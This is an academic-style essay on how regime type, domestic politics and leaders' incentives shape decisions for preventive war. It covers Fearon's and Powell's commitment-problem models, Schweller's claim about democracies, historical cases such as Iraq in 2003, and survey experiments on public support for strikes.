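# How regime type, domestic politics and leaders' incentives shape decisions for preventive war

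## Preventive war and the assumption that a state decides as one person

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker relative to its target later. The attacker may face no immediate danger. Its leaders see a rival's army, economy or weapons programs growing and conclude that fighting now would go better than fighting or negotiating years later. Historians have found this reasoning behind many decisions for war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, cites A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

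The standard theory of preventive war makes the unitary-actor assumption, which treats each state as a single person who adds up gains and losses for the whole country. In practice, presidents, party secretaries and generals make the decisions, and they bear only part of a war's losses but may lose office, or worse, over its result. Scholars still disagree about how far this changes the theory's predictions and whether the effect differs between democracies and autocracies.

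### Preventive war, preemptive war and preventive strikes

Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 illustrates the preventive motive. Levy recounts in *Preventive War* that Japanese leaders feared Russian power in East Asia would jump once Russia completed the trans-Siberian railway. They also watched Russia enlarge its Far Eastern fleet and fortify Port Arthur.

In a preemptive war, the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy 1987) gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as an example. A government that preempts would usually prefer no war at all, whereas a government that starts a preventive war prefers fighting soon to risking a worse war later.

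A preventive strike is a limited attack on the source of a rival's future strength, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Whether it leads to war depends largely on how the target responds. Levy adds that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the delay may be too short to justify the risk.

These categories are harder to apply to historical cases than to define. Levy is uneasy about treating preventive war as a type of war, because the label includes a cause in the name of what it is supposed to explain, and he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. He uses the term for wars in which that motive was the primary cause. Governments also disguise what they are doing. Some try to provoke the rival into moving first so that it gets the blame, while others present a war of conquest as a regrettable necessity. Levy concluded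 in his 1987 article that outward behavior can look the same in preventive and preemptive cases, so researchers have to reconstruct what the leaders wanted.

### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so in principle there is always some division of the disputed stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore asks why the rising state, which is still weak and does not want to be attacked, does not make enough concessions to satisfy the declining one.

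Fearon's answer is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Once it is stronger, it can demand new terms, the other side will have to give way, and no higher authority exists to enforce the old bargain. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger, so the problem does not depend on mistrust of the rival's character. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

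Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. The rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of the source of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way: a power that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it.

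In a simple example, two states dispute a stake worth 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the stake in both. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.75, but its chance will fall to 0.30 by the second. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by 15 and the rising state's by 10. Both states know all of this, and the declining state makes the last offer.

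If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

0.75 × 200 − 15 = 150 − 15 = 135.

If it keeps the peace, it can take the whole stake in the first period, because the rising state would rather give up 100 now than fight while it is weak. In the second period the rising state could expect 0.70 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will accept an offer of 60. The declining state keeps the other 40, which is the 30 it could expect to win by force before costs plus the 10 that the rising state saves by not fighting. Peace therefore yields

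100 + (30 + 10) = 140.

The country should not attack. The rising state also does better without a war, since it ends up with 60 instead of the 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40 it could expect from fighting now.

The margin is only 5, and a steeper decline would reverse it. If the chance of winning were going to fall to 0.20, peace would be worth 100 + (20 + 10) = 130, and even a perfectly public-spirited government would attack. A binding promise of 40 to the declining state in the second period would give it 140 and the rising state 60, which both would prefer to war. The commitment problem is that the rising state would have no reason to keep this promise once the second period came.

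It also matters who makes the offers. Powell lets the declining state make them, as this example does, while Fearon lets the rising state make the demands. Under Fearon's setup, the declining state in the original example would get only 30 − 15 = 15 in the second period and 115 in all, so it would attack. The version with 140 is useful because the country as a whole has no reason to go to war, so any war would have to be explained by something inside the country.

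### A leader in place of the state

Now suppose one person decides, and he bears only 5 of the 15 in costs, while soldiers, their families and taxpayers bear the other 10. For him war is worth 150 − 5 = 145 and peace is still worth 140, so he attacks. He judges the balance of power correctly and values the stake exactly as much as his country does. In this example, any leader who bears less than 10 of the 15 will choose war.

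Fearon begins his article by naming such cases, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs, as one of three kinds of explanation for war. He then sets them aside, but in a footnote he calls mechanisms of this sort "very important empirically" and concedes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. The simplification is useful because it shows that war can break out even between governments that serve their countries faithfully, but it was not meant to show that most governments do so.

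Domestic politics can enter the calculation in four places, and the same numbers show how little it takes in each.

As in the example, every leader escapes some of the costs of a war, but political systems differ in how well the people who bear those costs can punish him for them, through elections or a revolt in the ruling party. Later theorists use the term "political bias" for the resulting gap between the leader's ratio of gains to costs and the country's.

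A leader's decision also depends on what victory or defeat would mean for him personally. Suppose a leader feels the full cost of 15, but victory is worth an extra 10 to him because it would secure his hold on office. With a 0.75 chance of winning, that adds 7.5 and raises the expected value of war to 142.5, so he attacks. A personal penalty of 30 for defeat would exactly cancel this bonus. Levy reports strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war, but the consequences of losing office also vary by regime. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, examines what happened to autocrats immediately after they left power. In personalist regimes, where one leader controls appointments and the security forces and no group can hold him to account, 69 percent were exiled, imprisoned or killed. In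 party-based regimes, where a ruling party's elite can constrain or remove the leader, the figure was 37 percent. These figures cover departures of many kinds, so they measure the danger of losing power, and only indirectly the danger of losing a war.

A leader also depends on his advisers to estimate the odds. If they put the chance of winning now at 0.80 when it is really 0.75, war appears to be worth 145, and he attacks in the mistaken belief that this serves the country. Any estimate above 0.775 is enough to make him attack. An exaggerated forecast of decline has the same effect, as the case with 0.20 showed. Levy listed the military's influence in politics among the factors that affect the strength of the preventive motive, along with leaders' political insecurity and their attitude to risk.

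Finally, leaders differ in how much they care about the second period. The benefits of a preventive war lie mostly in the future, when someone else may hold office. The leader who feels only 5 of the costs will attack if he values both periods equally, but he prefers peace if he discounts the second by more than about 14 percent. At a discount of 50 percent, for example, war is worth 107.5 to him and peace 120. Levy suggests that elections may make leaders care less about the future, since a leader answers for a war fought now but can leave the costs of delay to his successors. But he also points to research showing that people take more risks when they face losses, and discount future losses less than future gains. A leader may therefore care more about a slow national decline than his term of office would suggest.

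All four adjustments keep a single decision-maker and change only what he values or believes. Powell goes further and describes factions inside a country that compete over how to divide its resources. A faction that expects to lose power cannot trust its rivals to respect today's division later, and this domestic commitment problem can lead to an international war that would not occur if the states were unitary actors.

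### How researchers measure regime type and conflict

Regime type means the kind of political system a country has, especially how leaders gain office and who can remove them. To test whether it affects war, researchers need to assign each country a number or category for each year. The two most common ways of doing this measure different things.

Polity, a long-running index maintained by the Center for Systemic Peace, rates countries on a scale from −10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. The project's description, reposted by EDGE Funders, recommends treating scores of −10 to −6 as autocracies, −5 to +5 as mixed systems called "anocracies", and +6 to +10 as democracies. According to UCF's library guide *The Polity Project*, the score is based on six measures, which cover how a country recruits its chief executive, what constrains the executive and how open political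 competition is. The constraints bear most directly on war, because they concern who can block the executive's decision to fight.

Coders have to exercise judgment, and their choices affect whether the United States now counts as a democracy. According to the Center for Systemic Peace, the country's Polity score fell to +5 at the end of 2020, returned to +8 in 2021, and has stood at 0 since January 20, 2025, with the president's authority coded as unlimited. The V-Dem Institute, a research group based in Sweden, compiles a rival set of measures. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years, but still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes. The United States was therefore a democracy when it attacked Iran in 2025 by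 V-Dem's coding, but not by Polity's.

A scale of this kind also captures little of the difference among autocracies. Geddes and colleagues found that military and personalist dictatorships receive similar Polity scores, although a general who answers to other generals is in a very different position from a dictator who has jailed them. Their data set covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and sorts them by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A ruling party controls them in a party-based regime (which they call "dominant-party"), the officer corps in a military regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a narrow circle around one man in a personalist regime. The data set also includes hybrids and two rarer types. To tell military from personalist rule, the coders record facts such as who commands the security forces and whether the dictator has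 had fellow officers killed or imprisoned.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead classify regimes numerically, by comparing the size of the selectorate (the people with a say in choosing the leader) with that of the winning coalition (the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office). Geddes and colleagues object that two dictatorships can have the same ratio between these groups while only one has a group able to restrain the leader. This objection seems fair for decisions about war. Geddes and colleagues' own categories also have a weakness, because they describe a regime in broad terms, while a leader's power can grow over the years. The later data behind their book *How Dictatorships Work*, described on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* page, add traits that change over time, including a measure of personalism.

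The usual unit of conflict in statistical studies is the militarized dispute, a recorded threat, display or use of force between states. Wars are rare, so disputes give researchers far more cases. But the category is broad enough to include both a naval show of force and an invasion, and it doesn't record motive. A finding that some kind of regime starts more disputes therefore doesn't show whether it is more likely to start preventive wars.

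The Correlates of War project, the standard source for data on national capabilities, tracks such things as armed forces, economies and populations. Levy points out that these indicators capture gradual growth well but miss sudden jumps in power, such as a completed railway, a large arms purchase or a nuclear program, which are often what frightened the attacker. Whether one counts only wars or all militarized disputes matters just as much for Schweller's claim in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, because a raid on a reactor is a militarized dispute but need not be a war.

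## The claim that democracies do not start preventive wars

Many people believed some version of the political scientist Schweller's claim before he tested it. Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, said that democracies do not make preventive attacks "except with great difficulty". According to *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), scholars and statesmen of the early Cold War readily accepted that the United States could not start a preventive war. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller proposed a model of why democracies hold back and checked it against the history of the great powers.

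### The argument and its scope

Schweller's model starts from the fact that in a democracy the people who bear the burdens of a war can vote. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) sets out the reasoning in detail. War brings conscription, higher taxes and deaths, so citizens are reluctant to fight, especially when nobody has attacked them. A leader who starts a preventive war takes an immediate political risk. If he wins, the danger never appears, so he cannot prove to voters that it would have. The legislature may also refuse to support the war.

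Democratic leaders also find it hard to win support for war against a distant threat, because voters have to accept a forecast that war is likely anyway and would go worse later. Silverstone expects voters to keep hoping for a peaceful way out unless the adversary's character or past conduct makes war look nearly certain. An autocrat doesn't have to make this argument in public. The historian Alfred Vagts observed that aristocrats in secret councils had usually made the case for preventive war. The diplomat George Kennan thought that the American separation of powers involved too many people for such a decision to be secret or quick.

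Schweller's last premise is that a democracy's policies must ultimately conform to its society's moral values. He holds that citizens raised on ideas of individual liberty recoil from killing countless soldiers on the assumption that their own future safety depends on it.

The model combines the regimes of the declining power and its challenger. Schweller expects a declining autocracy to favor preventive war whatever the challenger's regime, since its domestic politics lack these obstacles. A declining democracy instead accommodates the challenger, forms a defensive alliance or builds up its own arms, depending on the challenger's regime. Accommodation makes most sense between two democracies, as when Britain gave way to the rising United States at the end of the nineteenth century. Against an autocracy, a democracy is more likely to form an alliance or rearm. These are tendencies with exceptions,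 and Schweller notes that France under Napoleon III stood aside in 1866 while Prussia and Austria fought over the leadership of Germany.

He surveyed past wars and did case studies that include the Rhineland crisis of 1936, American policy toward the Soviet Union, and Israel. He found that every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, was started by a non-democracy.

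He limits this finding in his footnotes. He counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, he treats imperial conquest as separate from international politics, and he expects public opinion and institutions to restrain attacks on strong opponents but not on weak ones.

### Britain and France in the 1930s

German rearmament gave Britain and France a strong motive for preventive war. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that treaties required Germany to keep demilitarized, and neither Britain nor France responded with force.

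Statements by British politicians fit Schweller's premise about voters. When Winston Churchill accused the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, of having neglected rearmament, Baldwin answered that he could think of no surer way to lose an election than to campaign for rearmament. If voters would not pay for weapons, they were unlikely to support an attack. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary in 1936, later wrote that "literally nobody" in Britain had been prepared to use force. He wrote that even the most warlike wanted to go first to the Council of the League of Nations, which he was sure would not have endorsed the use of force.

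However, Britain also had a reason to wait that would have applied equally to a dictatorship. Levy, citing his 2007 research with Norrin Ripsman, reports that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and he calls this the critical factor behind appeasement. The commitment problem is much weaker for a state that expects to catch up, because it has less to fear from the terms it would face later and gains time to arm by keeping the peace.

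Historians also disagree about whether an attack in 1936 could have worked. Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was by then far stronger than France and Britain combined, and that the last good opportunities had come in the first half of the decade. Williamson Murray thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. If Schuker is right, the Rhineland crisis was not an opportunity for preventive war, and French and British restraint is poor evidence for Schweller's claim.

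Silverstone later offered an explanation closer to Schweller's. He argued that British and French leaders feared that even a successful preventive war would lack legitimacy at home, divide their publics and leave an unstable postwar order. This explanation concerns preventive war in particular, whereas Baldwin's voters disliked military spending of any kind. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs more evidence, both for 1936 and for other cases.

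### Truman, Eisenhower and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and several generals and officials wanted to use them before the Soviet Union could build its own. Truman and Eisenhower both decided against it. This is the best case for judging how much moral objections mattered, because some of their reasoning survives in private documents.

The clearest evidence for Schweller's claim comes from 1950. That April, Truman's advisers completed NSC-68, a secret paper on American strategy. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs and would have 200 by the middle of 1954, enough to deliver about 100 to American targets. They still rejected preventive war, writing that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", many of whom would doubt that it was a just war. Truman took the same position in public and called preventive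 wars "weapons of dictators". The moral argument in NSC-68 deserves more weight than Truman's public statement because the paper was secret and not written to impress the public.

The years before 1950 are less informative, because the United States could not have carried out a preventive attack. It had 13 atomic weapons in July 1947 and about 50 during the Berlin crisis of 1948, with 32 bombers to deliver them. The war plan some officials were urging on Truman in 1948 required about 100 weapons. Silverstone concludes that moral limits were never really tested in this period. He adds that Truman worked hard for international control of atomic weapons and never began a crash program to build the force needed for a preventive war. This would fit a moral objection, but Truman also believed that the United States would stay well ahead for years, which made an attack seem unnecessary.

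Eisenhower was willing to consider preventive war. In September 1953, after a Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. He brought the question up again at a National Security Council meeting in June 1954 and said that he had never raised it facetiously.

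By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. Silverstone reconstructs three reasons from the documents: Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans, Eisenhower could not imagine what to do with the world after winning, and Congress could not meet, deliberate and vote in secret. The third reason does stem from democracy, but it was an obstacle to surprise, not a moral objection, and Eisenhower's own moral reasoning had pointed toward war.

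Scholars disagree about how much norms explain this restraint. According to Silverstone, George Quester credits American democratic norms, while Marc Trachtenberg, whose article "A Wasting Asset" is a standard study of the episode, gives weight to both norms and strategy. Silverstone finds the two hard to separate. A president who fears retaliation gives up little by condemning an attack as immoral. The attack would also have required many nuclear weapons and killed enormous numbers of civilians. No autocracy has started a nuclear preventive war either, so American restraint may owe nothing to democracy.

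Opinion polls complicate the premise that it is hard to convince the public of distant threats. In October 1954, 64 percent of Americans told Gallup that a major war with the Soviet Union was bound to come sooner or later. But that August, 76 percent had rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and only 13 percent had agreed. The pollsters did not ask why, so the opposition could reflect moral objections or fear of the war's consequences.

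### Iraq in 2003

The American invasion of Iraq is a better test, since the United States could expect to win without nuclear weapons and with losses that many voters would accept. President Bush and his supporters in Congress described a danger that was still developing, although the administration called its policy "preemption". The CIA thought Iraq was unlikely to attack with chemical or biological weapons unless the United States attacked first. A few weeks before the invasion, Silverstone called the coming war preventive and said it would be the first preventive war fought by a democracy.

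In October 2002 the House authorized the Iraq war by 296 votes to 133, and 77 percent of the Senate voted in favor. Silverstone read the transcripts of both debates and recorded the reasons members gave. Among the opponents who spoke in the House, 70 percent rejected preventive war on principle, but they made up only 23 percent of all speakers. In the Senate, 22 members objected to the doctrine, but nine of them still voted for the resolution. An amendment that would have allowed force only against an imminent threat won 30 votes.

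A norm against preventive war therefore existed, and many politicians took it seriously enough to explain it at length. But it was a minority view, held mostly by liberals, and even Senate liberals favored the war by 21 to 19. Schweller's moral premise holds only if the objection is widespread enough to stop a government.

The evidence fits his premise about distant threats better. When pollsters asked in mid-2002 about hostile states in general, 66 percent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 percent preemptive action. Yet support for removing Saddam Hussein by force never fell below 50 percent in the polls that Silverstone collected. Fear of terrorism explains much of the difference. In the House, 71 percent of the resolution's supporters cited either the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the risk that Iraq would arm terrorists. Among Americans who favored war, 79 percent falsely believed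 that Hussein had played a part in the attacks.

So a forecast of growing Iraqi power was not enough by itself, as Schweller would expect. But a government can connect a distant threat to a recent and frightening one. *When Democracies Choose War* (Katz 2017) treats the campaign for the Iraq war as the marketing of a "new product". If leaders can create the necessary belief, the need to persuade voters limits which arguments they use more than whether they start a war.

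Voters' support also depended on the expected casualties and on allied backing. In January 2003, 68 percent supported military action in general, but only 43 percent supported it if American casualties would be high, and 26 percent if allies would not support the war. Silverstone points out that Americans reacted similarly before the Gulf War of 1991, which was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Aversion to casualties makes democracies cautious about any war in which they expect heavy losses, but it gives them no special reason to avoid preventive wars.

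### Levy's reassessment and the problem of coding

The Iraq war prompted a new look at Schweller's claim. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, Levy (2008) reassessed the relationship between regime type and preventive war. In 2011, he cited that address for the conclusion that it is too strong to say democracies never start preventive wars. He thought it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states, but said that researchers still had to test this. He also noted that American attitudes toward preventive war had changed over time, which makes it risky to treat the norms of 1950 as a permanent feature of democracy.

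A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that democracies never start preventive wars. To test the weaker claim that they do so less often than other regimes, researchers have to count how often each kind of regime had the opportunity and how often it attacked. Both tests depend on how researchers classify a small number of cases.

Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, the Sinai campaign, shows why wars are difficult to classify by motive. *Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) examines the campaign as a possible exception to the rule that democracies do not start preventive wars. In 1955 Egypt arranged to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders already believed that a second war with Egypt was inevitable, and Levy reports that their failure to obtain arms from France or the United States strengthened the case for attacking before Egypt could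 use its new weapons. But Israel also wanted to end raids from Gaza and reopen the Straits of Tiran to its shipping, and it went to war in concert with Britain and France. Levy suggests that calling the campaign a preventive war would be misleading if other conditions were as necessary as the preventive motive.

Whether democracies have started preventive wars can depend on how large a part prevention must play in the motive. If it has to be sufficient by itself, Levy knows of no case under any regime. If it only has to contribute, Sinai and Iraq in 2003 both count, and perhaps the Gulf War too. Levy lists fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability among the primary rationales that American leaders gave in 1991, while Silverstone treats that war as a response to Iraqi aggression. Levy's standard, that prevention be the primary cause, falls between these two and leaves room for judgment in almost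 every case. Researchers have to apply the same standard to the autocratic wars on Schweller's list, most of which historians have also attributed to mixed motives.

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths excludes Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor. This is awkward because a major Iraqi response would have turned the same Israeli decision into a war. Schweller could reply that leaders order such raids because they expect little retaliation, so voters have little to fear. That answers the objection to his argument about voters' fears, but his moral premise should apply to any unprovoked attack, however brief.

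There are also very few great-power cases. Democratic great powers have had perhaps five good opportunities for preventive war: Britain when the United States overtook it, Britain again as Germany built its navy before 1914, Britain and France in the 1930s, and the United States when first the Soviet Union and then China developed nuclear weapons. (Theodore Roosevelt wrote in 1897 that if he were an Englishman he would seize the first chance to crush the German navy.) Suppose, purely for illustration, that every kind of regime attacks in 30 percent of such situations. The probability that democracies would have started no war in five independent opportunities is

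0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

Even if regime type made no difference, an unbroken record of restraint would then occur by chance about one time in six. It would take nine opportunities to bring that probability below 5 percent. The real cases are also not independent, since the same few countries appear repeatedly.

| Case | What happened | Coding decision | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
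| Britain and France against Germany, 1936 | No attack | Was Germany still weak enough for an attack to succeed? | Supports it only if the answer is yes |
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–54 | No attack | Does restraint from nuclear war count, when no autocracy has started one? | Weak support at best |
| Israel against Egypt, 1956 | War | Was Egypt's growing strength the main motive? | Refutes "never" if yes, but not the finding about great powers |
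| Israel against Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Air raid | Does a strike with few deaths count as a war? | Refutes "never" only if yes |
| United States against Iraq, 2003 | War | Was prevention the main motive, and does the claim cover weak targets? | Refutes "never" if both answers are yes |

The Iraq War is the strongest counterexample to the claim that democracies never start preventive wars. The United States is a great power, most measures classed it as a democracy in 2003, and the fighting easily passed the threshold for war. A defender of Schweller could deny that prevention was the main motive, but this is hard to reconcile with what the president and Congress said at the time. A defender could also rely on his footnote about strong and weak opponents.

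### Do democracies attack only weak targets?

The footnote amounts to a narrower claim, that democracies attack preventively only when the target is much weaker. This follows from the premise about costs. In the previous section's numerical example, peace was worth 140 to the declining state and war was worth 150 minus its costs. A leader who feels the whole cost of the war attacks only if it is below 10, while one who feels a third of it attacks whenever it is below 30. Both would attack a weak opponent if the war cost less than 10, and neither would start a war that cost more than 30. They differ only when the cost is between 10 and 30, where the target is strong enough to raise the cost but not to make the war hopeless. If democratic leaders feel more of the cost, the difference between regimes should appear in wars against these fairly strong opponents.

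The historical cases mostly fit. Autocracies have started preventive wars against opponents of similar or greater strength, as Japan did against Russia in 1904 and Germany did against Russia and France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the extreme example, and Levy calls it an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely use preventive war against stronger ones. No democratic great power has done anything similar. In 2003, by contrast, the United States invaded Iraq, which its secretary of state, Colin Powell, had described as being in "a fairly weakened state".

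Sinai is the most difficult case for the narrower claim. Egypt was much larger than Israel, and the arms deal threatened to make it stronger on the battlefield as well. Compared with Israel alone, Egypt was not much weaker, but it was heavily outmatched by Israel, Britain and France together. Counting the allies seems closer to the comparison that Israeli leaders made, since allied support affects both the chance of winning and the likely cost. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because almost any opponent is weak compared with a democracy that has strong enough allies.

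Another weakness of the comparison between regimes is that all the autocratic attacks on strong opponents listed here took place before 1945, when no target had nuclear weapons. Since then, attacking a great power has carried the risk of nuclear retaliation, and autocracies have also avoided such attacks. The contrast rests on a few wars by Germany and Japan and on the restraint of Britain and France in the same decades, and Ripsman and Levy attribute Britain's restraint largely to factors other than democracy.

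Even if the narrower claim is true, it rules out few of the preventive wars a modern democracy might want to start. A weak country can pose a serious future threat if it is about to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq could never have overtaken the United States, but Silverstone notes that American officials expected an Iraqi bomb to make any later war more dangerous and to limit what the United States could do in the Gulf. In such cases the preventive motive is strongest just before the target becomes dangerous, when an attack still seems to carry little risk. Iran was a target of this kind when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026. Leaders also act on the losses and expense they expect, and the Iraq war proved far longer and more expensive than the one Congress had debated.

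## What survey experiments show about public support for preventive strikes

Schweller argues that voters dislike the losses and expense of war and also think it wrong to attack first. Ordinary polls, such as Gallup's 1954 poll on war with the Soviet Union, can't easily separate these two motives. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of the same story, changing one detail at a time, and randomly assign each respondent a version to read. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including party and temperament. If their answers differ by more than chance would likely produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the changed detail.

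### Regime type, threat and morality

The best-known experiment on preventive strikes comes from research on why democracies rarely fight each other. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks surveyed 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States for *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally, how much it traded with the respondent's country and how strong its conventional forces were. They asked whether respondents would support an attack on its nuclear sites.

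In Britain, about 34 percent of respondents supported a strike if the target was not a democracy and about 21 percent if it was. In the United States, the figures were about 53 and 42 percent. Knowing that the target was a democracy therefore reduced support by roughly 13 points in Britain and 11 in the United States. But about half of the Americans were willing to bomb a non-democracy that had not attacked anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a general moral objection to preventive strikes.

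To find out why the target's regime mattered, Tomz and Weeks also asked respondents how threatening the country would be, what a strike would cost, whether it would succeed and whether it would be immoral. They used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is due to a change in a particular belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people who feel threatened falls by 15 points when the country is called a democracy, and that people who feel threatened are 30 points more likely to support a strike. The change in perceived threat then accounts for 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 points of the drop in support. Tomz and Weeks found that democracy reduced support mainly because respondents saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less dangerous and an attack on it as more wrong. Expectations of cost and success explained little.

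This result explains only why people treat democracies and autocracies differently as targets, not why they support or oppose strikes in general. Someone who expects heavy losses from bombing any country will oppose both attacks, so the analysis will not detect that fear of losses. The evidence for the second step is also weaker than for the first, because the researchers assigned the regime at random but not the beliefs.

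Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that the word "democracy" leads Americans to assume that a country is mostly white. They adapted the Tomz and Weeks scenario and told some respondents the country's racial makeup as well as its regime type. If the effect of democracy shrinks once people know the racial makeup, part of it must have come from their assumptions about race. Rathbun and his co-authors conclude that these assumptions explain much of the effect, especially among respondents who score high on ethnocentrism. They are challenging a result that other researchers have reproduced in many different countries, so the question is still far from settled. If they are right, the moral reluctance to strike found in these experiments applies mostly to countries that Americans see as similar to their own, which do not include Iran or North Korea.

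### Success, casualties and who attacked first

A second group of experiments deals with nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and asked Americans whether they would rather use conventional or nuclear weapons. About 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but just over half did when the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one only 45 percent. Respondents seem to have cared most about whether the attack would work.

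*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) adapts the choice Truman faced in 1945 to an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between invading Iran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and bombing an Iranian city to force a surrender. Sagan said in Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) that 60 percent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. The researchers offered some respondents a third choice, a deal in which Iran's supreme leader would give up political power but stay on as a spiritual leader. Of these respondents, 41.1 percent preferred the deal, but 40.3 percent still preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians.

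Journalists and scholars often cite these results as evidence of how hawkish Americans are, but Iran starts the war in the survey's scenario. Preble (2017) pointed out in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that people who would retaliate on this scale might still refuse to attack first, and he called for experiments that changed this part of the scenario.

Ordinary polls produced contradictory results on whether Americans would support attacking North Korea. In September 2017, Gallup found that 58 percent favored "military action" if economic and diplomatic efforts failed, while the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 40 percent favored airstrikes on nuclear production facilities and 28 percent favored sending troops to destroy them. Neither pollster told respondents how many people would die or whether the attack would work. *What do Americans really think about conflict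 with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino 2019) reports a survey experiment that gave respondents estimates of both.

Haworth and her co-authors wrote a news article in which North Korea resumes tests of a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, and the American government considers a large preventive airstrike. They randomly assigned 3,000 Americans to read one of six versions. With about 500 people in each group, a difference between two groups is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 6 percentage points.

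In every preventive version of the scenario, most respondents preferred not to strike. Forty-one percent preferred to launch a conventional strike when it had a 90 percent chance of destroying North Korea's ability to retaliate, but only 23 percent did when the chance was 50 percent. Support was higher when North Korea had first attacked an American ship and killed 46 sailors, with 52 percent preferring a massive conventional response.

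The number of deaths had a much weaker effect than the chance of success. A third of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, and this share did not change significantly when the number rose to 1.1 million. But as the expected deaths increased, support fell from 26 to 7 percent among people who oppose the death penalty and rose from 38 to 49 percent among those who favor it, although the rise could be due to chance.

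Even American deaths mattered less than one might expect. In one version, North Korean retaliation could kill up to 13,500 Americans in South Korea. In another, it could also hit three American cities and kill 300,000 more. With a 10 percent chance of retaliation, the expected number of American deaths was at most

0.10 × 13,500 = 1,350

in the first version and

0.10 × 313,500 = 31,350

in the second. Support did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Haworth and her co-authors suggest that the danger to American cities made the threat seem more urgent, and that some people treated a 90 percent chance of success as a certainty. Respondents reacted strongly only when the strike became as likely to fail as to succeed, which raised the expected number of American deaths to about 157,000.

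These results give leaders an incentive to exaggerate a strike's odds of success. When the researchers gave no estimate of success, a third of respondents put the chance that a conventional strike would destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons at 75 percent or more. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, has said that no airstrike could do this, because nobody knows where all the weapons are.

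### Experiments in other countries

Most of this research comes from the United States. A Lawfare article describes experiments in the United States and India that used scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported using nuclear weapons, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack.

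There is less evidence from autocracies. In an experiment with Brazilian and Chinese respondents, United Nations approval affected support for force more than the target's regime did. Once the researchers took UN approval into account, the Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other countries. This fits the idea that people who live in democracies are the most reluctant to attack other democracies. But the experiment concerned the use of force in general, and it can't show how much Chinese leaders care about public opinion.

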